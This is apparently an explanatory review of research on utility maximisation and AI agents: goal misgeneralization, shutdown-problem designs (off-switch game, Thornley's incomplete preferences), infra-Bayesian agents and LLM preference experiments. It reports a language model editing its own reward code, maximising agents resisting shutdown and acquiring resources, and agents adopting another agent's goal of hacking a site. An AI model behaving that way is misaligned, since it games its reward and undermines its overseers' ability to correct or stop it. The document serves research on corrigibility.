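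*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, shows how a system can be skilled without pursuing what its developers rewarded. The researchers trained an agent on a video game in which it earned reward by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. Its behaviour fits both a habit of running right and a goal of reaching the end.

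Training can lead a system to seek reward itself, though in one experiment it rarely did. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on tasks where it could earn reward by increasingly serious cheating. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. The model edited this code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials.

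One reason to expect capable AI systems to become maximisers is that training could favour models that search for actions that serve some goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that a model too small to store a good response to every situation may do better by searching in this way. There is some evidence that training can produce planning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues found that a chess network represented its own best future moves and used them to choose its current one, although nobody had programmed it to do this.

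Long tasks add to the pressure. If an agent has a 2 per cent chance of abandoning its plan at each step, it will finish about 82 per cent of 10-step tasks, but only about one in 24,000 tasks of 500 steps. Developers who reward finished work will therefore favour agents that stick to an aim, and competition between developers will strengthen the effect. Grace (2021) defends a similar view against Rohin Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Grace holds that coherence arguments give a reason to expect pressure towards goals, even if they don't prove that AI systems will have them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that this pressure applies only to agents with preferences that their own choices could thwart.

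Sticking to a plan for 500 steps also requires much less than complete preferences. An agent might build a website without undoing its own work and still have no preference between websites and hospitals. Training affects such comparisons only indirectly unless the tasks include them. The case for consistency within tasks is therefore much stronger than the case for a single utility function covering everything.

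### Rational agents without the theory

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues reject maximisation even as an ideal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that human values may be incommensurable, and that a rational agent can leave such values unranked, so it need not follow expected-utility theory. They add that the theory does not distinguish acceptable preferences from terrible ones. A machine that wanted to burn every library could satisfy all the axioms. They therefore propose that developers align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

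A defender of the theory can reply that an assistant with several standards still has to trade them off. In Yudkowsky's example of inconsistent trading, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends up with one orange and only five apples. Similarly, an assistant that gave up a lot of accuracy for a little brevity in one answer, and a lot of brevity for a little accuracy in the next, could have given its users more of both by trading them off consistently.

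This reply works for qualities that an agent can trade off in small amounts. It gives less reason to think that an assistant needs a rate of exchange between brevity and, say, keeping a confidence, because the assistant's role may require it to keep confidences. The assistant could also avoid Alice's mistake by using a consistent rate within each kind of task, without completely ranking everything it might do.

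Later work supports both sides. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that larger language models' choices fit a utility function better than smaller models' do, which suggests that models may become more like maximisers whether or not rationality requires it. *On The Independence Axiom* supports Zhi-Xuan and Carroll's position with a different argument. It defends agents whose preferences have no gaps but who evaluate a plan as a whole instead of averaging over its branches.

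### Which fears depend on maximisation

Omohundro illustrated the risk with a robot built to win chess games. It would win no more games once it was switched off, so it would try to prevent that. It would also seek more computers, and it would resist changes to its goal because a robot with a different goal would win fewer games. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) derives the drive for resources from maximising expected utility.

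Much of this reasoning needs only an agent that pursues a goal and plans ahead. Suppose the robot's task is to win 100 chess games, and it has won 40. If it is determined to finish and foresees that someone will switch it off, it has a reason to prevent that. It may also have a reason to acquire more computers, since they could help it finish. It would have these reasons even if its preferences about everything other than chess were cyclic or missing.

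Maximisation makes a difference when the task is almost certainly complete. Suppose the robot has counted 100 wins and is 99.9 per cent sure that it counted correctly. A robot that considers this good enough will stop. A maximiser that cares only about having won 100 games will take over another computer to recheck the records if doing so raises the probability to 99.95 per cent. The fear that a machine with a modest task would keep acquiring resources without limit depends on this kind of maximisation.

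The claim that capable agents must complete their preferences also matters because some proposals for keeping AI systems easy to shut down rely on deliberate gaps in their preferences. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a capable agent may have a reason to close those gaps, but an agent that follows a rule like Thornley's could keep them.

An agent can also be a maximiser without being dangerous. Any behaviour fits some utility function, including always shutting down when asked. Bales therefore thinks that predictions about AI need assumptions about the system's goals. A robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible, anywhere and at any time, has a reason to acquire almost any resource, but one whose only goal is to win its current game within the next hour has little use for most resources.

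## Designing artificial agents without a complete utility function or prior

A robot that maximises the number of chess games it wins has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Several groups of researchers have tried to design agents that lack this reason, or that cope better with not knowing what the world is like. They all start with a model of an agent that maximises expected utility and relax part of it. Some make the agent unsure what it should want, some leave gaps in its preferences, and others replace its single set of probabilities with a range.

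### The standard model

A widely used AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Naudé quotes, defines the field as the study of agents that "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". An agent in this sense is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything perceived so far. The standard model adds a number for the agent to maximise. In reinforcement learning, this number is the total of rewards received step by step, with later rewards usually counting for less. The agent looks for the policy, or rule of action, with the highest expected total.

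In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, the limiting case of an agent with a complete prior and a complete goal. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program can describe and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. AIXI updates these weights as it observes the world, and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept that such an agent would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

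An agent of this kind can learn from people, but it has no reason of its own to let them correct it. Suppose a robot's utility function assigns 1 to fetching the coffee and 0 to everything else, and its owner reaches for the off switch. She may have seen a wet floor that the robot has missed, so the robot has a reason to find out why she is reaching. But she can't tell it anything about what is worth doing, because its utility function already specifies that. If the floor is dry, letting her press the switch only lowers the chance of coffee because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

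Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, contrasts the utility maximiser with what he calls an active predictor, an idea from theoretical neuroscience. Its goal is a probability distribution g over observations, as if it expected to see what it wants to see. The surprise of an observation x is −ln g(x), so a creature whose distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The agent picks the policy with the lowest value of

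expected surprise − expected information,

where the second term measures how much the observations will reveal about the hidden state of the world.

Suppose g assigns 0.9 to warmth and 0.1 to cold, so their surprises are 0.11 and 2.30. Staying put leaves the agent warm with probability 0.8 and reveals nothing, so its score is just its expected surprise, 0.54. Opening a door is equally likely to let in warm or cold air, and shows for certain whether the next room is heated. Its expected surprise is 1.20, but subtracting the information gain of ln 2, or 0.69, gives a score of 0.51. The agent opens the door because that score is lower. A maximiser with the utility function ln g would stay put unless it could use the information later.

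The active predictor needs less computing power than an ideal maximiser, because it can use approximate beliefs and it values information without planning what to do with it. But its goal is just as complete. One can rewrite any bounded utility function over observations as a goal distribution, and a predictor whose distribution favours the arrival of coffee has as little reason to accept the off switch as the first robot had. It might watch its owner closely to gain information, but nothing it observed would change g.

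### Unsure what people want

An agent that is unsure of its utility function but can never learn more about it behaves exactly as if its utility function were the average of the candidates. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) therefore gives its robot a source of evidence, a person who can switch it off. The robot aims to maximise her utility but does not know how much she would value a certain act. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the act is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, that she knows which, and that switching off is worth 0. If she allows the act only when it is worth 10, waiting has an expected value of 6, compared with 2 for acting at once.

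| Robot's move | Act is worth 10 | Act is worth −10 | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than the next best move. If U is the act's value and the human always decides correctly, the gain from waiting is

min( E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) ),

here the smaller of 6 and 4. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the act might be good and might be bad. The human's decision gives the robot free information, as the jug of water gave the cook. Earlier, Nate Soares and colleagues had tried adding terms to a utility function to make an agent accept shutdown. At best, they got an agent that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

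The gain from waiting depends on the human responding to what the act is worth. If a fault cut the power at random, waiting would be worth 2 times the chance that the power stayed on, which is never better than acting at once.

The gain from waiting also depends on how sure the robot is and how often the human errs. Let p be the robot's probability that the act is good, with p above one half, and let e be the chance the human decides wrongly. Waiting is worth 10p − 10e and acting at once is worth 20p − 10, so the gain from waiting is 10(1 − p − e).

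| Robot's probability that the act is good | Gain if the human never errs | Gain if she errs 10% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

The robot defers only if it estimates that the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. This can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot would also refuse to defer to an adult.

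In their own model, a fallible human errs less often when the stakes are higher. She allows the act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the act's value, β measures how error-prone she is and e is here the base of natural logarithms. With β = 10, she makes the wrong decision about 27 per cent of the time when the act is worth 10 or −10, but only about once in 22,000 times when it is worth 100 or −100. But people may err more when the stakes are high, since such decisions are often harder to understand.

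As the robot sees more of its owner's choices, it becomes surer of her tastes and has less reason to defer to her. This does little harm if its confidence is justified, but the robot could also become nearly certain of something false, as the coin learner did. The designers must still list everything people might want and assign each possibility a probability, even though they no longer have to specify what people actually want.

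The robot must also infer what people want from their behaviour, and Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. If someone vetoes a cheap flight because she hates early mornings, the robot should look for a later one. If she wrongly believes that the airline is unsafe, it should show her the safety record. Naudé repeats a warning that an AI system that took its values from the most popular television series might take them from *Game of Thrones*, so the
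 choice of evidence also matters.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, change the game so that the human first reports some of her preferences and the robot estimates her utility function from them. Assuming that she is rational within the limits of her cognitive abilities, they prove that the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility. A standard neural network that outputs a single best guess does not do this. Representing uncertainty does not guarantee that the robot stays under supervision, however, because it may be only slightly uncertain.

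Gaps in the human's preferences cause another problem. Developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and usually don't let people say that they can't compare the two. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat this as error. If it estimates that she is wrong 30 per cent of the time, it will override her in the game above whenever it is more than 70 per cent sure. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want the robot's model of the human to allow for incomplete preferences. Such gaps probably explain some of the reversals in the experiment with bets on a dictionary's word of the day.

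### No preference about when to stop

Elliott Thornley, who argued that machines can keep gaps in their preferences without losing money, wants to put such gaps into the agent itself. His starting point is a theorem from 2024. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates it for an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it. Thornley makes six assumptions:

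- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is on the menu.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two results.
- It does not mind if probability moves between parts of a lottery that it considers equally good.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It does not care about tampering with the button as such, only about what follows.

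An agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the shutdown button isn't pressed will then reliably prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button. A safe agent must have no preference either way. If its preferences are complete, it must be exactly indifferent, so even the slightest change gives it a preference. For example, an agent that is indifferent between stopping after 10 deliveries and continuing until it has made 20 will resist shutdown as soon as it expects to make a 21st.

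Thornley's solution is an agent that has preferences only between courses of equal length, where a course is everything that happens from its start to its shutdown. The agent prefers 20 deliveries to 10 if both courses last a day, but has no preference between any one-day course and any two-day course. No number of extra deliveries would make it prefer to run for longer, whereas a large enough raise would settle the choice between law and music.

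Suppose the agent will run for either a short time or a long time, and can give up a coin to make the long run more likely.

| Act | Chance of a long run | Coins after a short run | Coins after a long run | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Pay to block the button | 0.9 | 1 | 5 | 4.6 |

An agent that maximises coins blocks the shutdown button. Thornley's agent compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long runs. It finds that blocking costs a coin in both cases, so it leaves the button alone. It maximises expected utility as if it could not affect how long it will run. The argument requires blocking to cost something. If blocking were free, these comparisons would give the agent no reason either to block the button or to leave it alone.

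Thorstad describes a test by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on small grids and reduced the reward when an agent repeatedly chose the same run length. The agents learned to vary the length at random and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

Thorstad objects that this makes them worse at their job. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100. An agent that chooses each half the time averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness, because the measure compares its result only with the best possible one for a run of the same length. He likens the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off keeping the money whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores that keeping the money makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores that it could have had the longer run.

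This loss is part of the design, because an agent that would extend its run to get 99 more coins would also have a reason to block its off switch to get them. The loss is smaller when people, rather than the agent, decide how long it runs.

More importantly, the precaution may be unnecessary. Thorstad points out that the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it for anything. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down could likewise change what an agent does, because the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also mind ignoring a request, which violates Thornley's last assumption.

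Both replies assume that the agent gives some weight to what people want, and Thornley intends his design for cases where training has failed to achieve this. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly trained agent is still far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, just as the dog sometimes disobeys him but will not eat him. This is a good reason not to infer a catastrophe from the theorem, which he does not dispute, but a weaker reason to do without the precaution, because an agent that is already almost sure it is right will give little weight to a request.

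Another argument for expecting agents to resist shutdown depends on a prior over goals. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training situations. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to keep running, few of these functions favour shutdown. Thorstad replies that trained systems generalise, so an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one.

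### Putting the shutdown instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues offer another solution to Thornley's problem. They first rederive the problem by assuming that the human's preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent, so that the two utilities add up. If obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 100, the agent will disobey for the sake of a task worth 101. Giving obedience a higher finite value doesn't solve this, because the agent will still disobey for a task worth more than that value.

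One proposal makes the value of being switched off depend on what the human has said. It ranks outcomes first by whether the agent obeys the shutdown instruction, and considers success at the task only when outcomes are equal in that respect. This lexicographic ranking violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, because no amount of success at the task can make up for even a small chance of disobedience.

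That strictness causes trouble when the agent is uncertain. If it compares expected values in this order, it will give up its task for any reduction in the chance of disobeying. For example, it would spend the day testing its microphone if that cut the chance of missing an instruction from one in a billion to one in two billion. Designers could tell the agent to ignore differences below some threshold, but they would have to choose the threshold, and the instruction would no longer have absolute priority. Benavoli and colleagues also concede that it is hard to learn from preference data how the value of shutdown depends on the instruction.

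### Planning for the worst environment

The designs described so far change the agent's goals, but infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, changes its beliefs. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of environments without giving each a probability, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set. This approach applies maxmin expected utility to agents that learn.

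The aim is to cope with a world missing from the agent's hypotheses. The coin learner considered only a 0.3 and a 0.6 chance of heads, and paid 55 cents for tickets worth 50. If she had allowed for every chance from 0.3 to 0.6, possibly changing from toss to toss, the tickets' worst-case value would have been 30 cents and she would have refused to buy them. The range includes a fair coin, so she would not have needed to think of that case. An agent without the capacity to describe its world exactly may still be able to represent a range that contains the truth.

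Ordinary maxmin agents can abandon their plans, as one did with the urn of 30 red balls and between 15 and 45 black ones. It preferred ticket IV (black or yellow) to ticket III (red or yellow) until it heard that the ball was not yellow. The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by keeping a record of what each distribution expected from the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. It values a payoff f at the lowest value of

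λ · E[f] + b

over the set. The expectation covers what can still happen, λ is the weight the distribution gave to all of that, and b is the value it gave to the rest. Both tickets would have paid $100 on yellow. The worst case for ticket III is an urn with 15 yellow balls, where it gets 33.3 from red and 16.7 from b, or 50 in all. Ticket IV gets 66.7 in every case, so the agent keeps it. The agent then rescales these values, which does not change their order. The drawback is that its choice between red and black depends on what yellow would have paid, although it knows that the ball is not yellow.

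*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms and sees the reward. Given only ordinary probabilities, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

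In one experiment, arm 1 pays out with a chance between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a chance between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, perhaps a hostile one, resets both chances before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, however often arm 1 has paid more. Aryal and colleagues defend not learning from past payments, because the mechanism might be making arm 1 look attractive only to cut its payments once the agent switches. Past payments therefore can't be used to predict the next one.

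That is right if only the worst case matters. But if the chances stayed at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent would lose an average of 0.3 on every pull. The Hedge method may offer a less drastic form of caution. If the agent could see what both arms would have paid, and the mechanism could not foresee the agent's random choices, Hedge would earn nearly as much as the better arm over many rounds, and so nearly 0.4 at worst. The comparison with Bayesian agents is also weak evidence, because those in the experiment were certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

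The agent does learn in a second experiment. One arm yields 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. The better arm also occasionally loses 1,000 if the world is risky (about one pull in a hundred, judging from the reported losses), but never if it is safe. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better, but none to whether the world is risky. Regret here is the expected shortfall compared with an agent that knows the true world.

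| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a well-informed Bayesian agent without knowing how common risky worlds are. In mostly safe ones, its caution gives it about a hundred times as much regret. The Bayesian agent that fails has a wildly wrong prior. Pulling the better arm gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a Bayesian agent that knows which arm is better avoids that arm whenever it thinks the chance of a risky world is above 4 per cent. A prior of one half would have made the failing agent as careful as the infra-Bayesian one. The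 results therefore support planning for the worst case only when designers have reason to fear that the agent's prior is badly wrong, not whenever they are unsure of it.

The designers still have to choose the set of hypotheses, and planning for the worst case would not have protected the agent if they had left out risky worlds. The program also handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only choices that do not affect later ones.

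### AIXI when its hypotheses fall silent

Some of the programs in AIXI's prior eventually stop making predictions, and no general method can identify them in advance. AIXI's probabilities for what it will see next can therefore add up to less than 1. The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent will die and receive no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. The agent then has a set of distributions, one for every way of spreading the missing probability over the possible futures, and values a policy by how well it does under the worst of them.

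Whether the end of an interaction is interpreted as death or as ignorance can change what the agent should do. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on, so always taking the safe action is worth 1. If the end means death, always taking the risky action is worth only 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. If the end means ignorance of what follows, and no reward can be lower than 1, even the worst future gives 1 at that step and every later one. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, which is better than the safe one.

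If rewards can be zero but never negative, the worst future gives zero reward, as death does. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations then give the same value, so ordinary AIXI already behaves as if it were planning for the worst. They also replace the reward total with any continuous utility function over the agent's whole history. Continuity excludes cases with no best policy, such as a prize of 1 − 1/t for first acting at step t, where waiting one more step always increases the prize.

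The extension makes only the agent's probabilities imprecise, and the agent still needs a utility for every possible history. Wyeth and Hutter caution that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism.

### Does the theory keep AI in small worlds?

In 2023 Naudé argued that expected-utility theory confines AI systems to small worlds. He meant the narrow systems of the time, such as chatbots and search engines, which could not, in Savage's proverb, cross a bridge when they came to it. He concluded that alignment, meaning whether AI systems do what people want and share their values, might be a less urgent concern for such systems, and that the remaining risks were better called safety issues.

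The argument applies to a designer who writes down an agent's states, probabilities and utilities, and so can include only what she has thought of. Developers do not build today's agents this way. They train a neural network to predict text and then reward it for following instructions and completing tasks, and nobody writes down a utility function for the resulting agent. The reward function does not serve as one, because a trained agent need not adopt the reward as its goal. The possibilities that developers think of limit the training tasks, but the agent can later meet situations they did not think of.

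Those situations have become much more open. Levine reports that in 2019 AI systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person seconds, and that by May 2026 they did so on tasks that take about sixteen hours. This shows that agents can do longer tasks, but not that they can work in larger worlds, because the tasks have definite tests of success. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, is stronger evidence. Hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal, hacking the site, that came from another AI agent rather than a human.

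Naudé limited his claim to the systems of 2023, so later agents show only that it is out of date. But his inference that alignment is less urgent because these systems operate in small worlds was doubtful even then. Levine describes a recommendation system whose designers want to benefit its users but measure success by time spent on the platform. Content that leaves people angry or anxious can score well because it holds their attention. The system operates in a small world and maximises the objective it was given, but that objective leaves out the benefit to users that its designers wanted.

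An agent without a written prior may still act as if it had one. Suppose it chooses between two treatments, one of which works only if the patient has a hidden condition and the other only if she does not. Experimenters vary the chance of the condition and find that the agent switches treatments at one third. It is then acting as if the first treatment, where it works, is twice as effective as the second. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that generalises this method. If an agent does well enough across many such changes to its environment, an observer who already knows its utility function can use its choices to work out an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. Without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the utility function and the model from behaviour alone, and for trained agents both are unknown.

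Naudé's description fits the experiments on alternative designs better than it fits the agents now in use. The coin collectors moved around small grids and the infra-Bayesian agents chose between two arms, so the researchers had listed every possible outcome in advance.

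## What language models do when their choices are tested

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between outcomes and test whether some utility function fits its answers, even though developers do not write one into the model. As with the print collector, a good fit is informative only if the researchers specify the outcomes in advance and the function predicts choices that they did not use to fit it.

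### From one-letter answers to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claimed that large language models have coherent preferences, which become more coherent as the models become more capable. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. In each prompt, they gave a model two of these as options A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. They usually repeated a prompt ten times, and swapped the two options because some models favour one letter. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so they used a program to repeatedly select new pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had come up less often.

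To turn the answers into utilities, they used a model of choice that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome x as a random quantity with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), which takes a new value each time someone asks. The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment, so

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and every variance is ½. The model then picks the best outcome over the middle one 84 per cent of the time, and the middle one over the worst 84 per cent of the time. It must also pick the best over the worst 98 per cent of the time, and this is a prediction that its answers could contradict. A program finds the means and variances that best match the observed answers,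 and the researchers check them against comparisons they had held back.

The researchers tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. The fitted utilities predicted the held-back answers better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The largest models had cyclic preferences in less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes, which expected-utility theory requires it to equal. Larger models also gave lower rankings than smaller models did to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. The researchers caution that this does not show that any current model resists changes to its values.

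Some of the rankings were disturbing. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form a · ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives, then used the curves to find how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly.

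Because the models had to pick one of two outcomes, their answers do not show whether they were indifferent between the outcomes or unable to rank them. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered B. The researchers interpret this as indifference, and counting such answers as an even split made the utilities fit much better. But a model that could not rank the outcomes, like the person torn between law and music, might give the same answers. The small-improvement test, for example adding $10 to one of the options, would help separate the two cases. Without such a test, the results show that larger models are more decisive, but not that their preferences are complete.

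### Do the rankings motivate anything?

Someone who prefers saving pandas to saving rats will usually work harder for a prize that saves pandas. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the same is true of seven language models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. For each model, they fitted one ranking of political policies and three of lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species. The rankings predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, and the worst of the 28 fits scored 0.889. So the main finding of *Utility Engineering* holds for newer models, at least within these topics.

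Next, each model wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries without knowing which outcome went with which entry. The researchers also compared other pairs of prompts to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the judges preferred the entry written under the first prompt in each pair.

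| Prompts compared | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Strong urging to do well or none | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

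The models' own rankings made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. The 95 per cent interval for the overall figure runs from 48.7 to 53.6, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Larger gaps in utility did not help, and the models did no better work when offered the prospect of saving 1,000 people than in a competition with no stated prize. Letting them reason before writing essays did not change the result either.

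Harmful prizes made the models' work worse, so the text about the sponsor had some influence, which counts against the idea that the models ignored it because they did not believe in the prize. Training to avoid helping with harm could produce this effect without any calculation of utilities. The results show that one cannot infer what a model will work for from what it picks when it has to reply A or B. They do not show that the models have no preferences, since a conscientious translator might also do equally good work for a charity she loves and one she merely tolerates.

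Preferences may still matter when the task is to choose or advise. Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences were reflected in their advice on donations and in which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Utility Engineering* reports a similar result for open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

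### Every prompt has its own utility function

A language model's one-word answer always fits a utility function of a kind, because of how the model produces it. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, set out the argument. (This is the economist Joy Buchanan, not James Buchanan.) A model writes text in units called tokens. Before each one, it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score uᵢ, and it then picks token i with probability

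P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ),

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. This is exactly the logit model that economists have used since the 1970s to infer people's utilities from their choices. The model behaves as if it added random noise to each score and took the highest total. Economists have to estimate a person's scores, whereas anyone with access to a language model's internal workings can read them off.

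The result holds for every model that picks tokens in this way, even one with random weights, so it is not evidence that a model has preferences. Within one prompt, each option has a single numerical score, so the ranking cannot be circular. A more informative test is whether options keep their relative scores when the prompt changes. Suppose portfolio A scores 2 and portfolio B scores 1, so that at a temperature of 1 the model picks A 2.7 times as often as B. The researcher then adds a third portfolio that is worse than both, and the model computes new scores of 2.5 for A and 1 for B. It now picks A 4.5 times as often as B, although neither portfolio has changed.

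Buchanan and Foster looked for such changes in twelve non-reasoning models that were publicly available in June 2026. The models chose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. They almost always preferred an investment with a higher return and less risk, and their rankings of three investments were almost always transitive. They did worse when the researchers moved an option to another position or added a clearly inferior one. This often changed how strongly a model favoured one option, but changed which option it favoured only when the model was close to indifferent.

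Expected-utility theory needs the strengths of an agent's preferences as well as their order. Suppose the best of three prizes has a utility of 1, the middle one 0.4 and the worst 0. The agent will prefer an even chance of the best or worst prize to getting the middle one for certain. If the utility of the middle prize rises to 0.6, the order stays the same, but the agent will now prefer the middle prize. An agent whose strengths of preference depend on an option's position in the list can therefore rank certain outcomes consistently and still change its preferences about gambles.

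All twelve models were averse to risk, though to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster measured this with the formula

V = μ − βR,

where μ is the expected return, R is the average squared return and a higher β means more aversion. For example, an investment returning 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent has an R of 0.0125, and one returning 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent has an R of 0.0544. A model with a β above 1.67 prefers the safer investment. The researchers could also train an open model to show a β of their choosing. In the same spirit, Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The default preferences are therefore easy to replace, at least in answers of this form.

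### Prices that do not add up

Developers have begun to build systems in which a language model reads a person's description of what she wants, estimates what she would pay for various items, and passes the estimates to a program that picks the best item. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked whether such estimates are consistent with one another. They asked for the most a user would pay for each item, and for the change in one offer's price that would make her indifferent between it and another.

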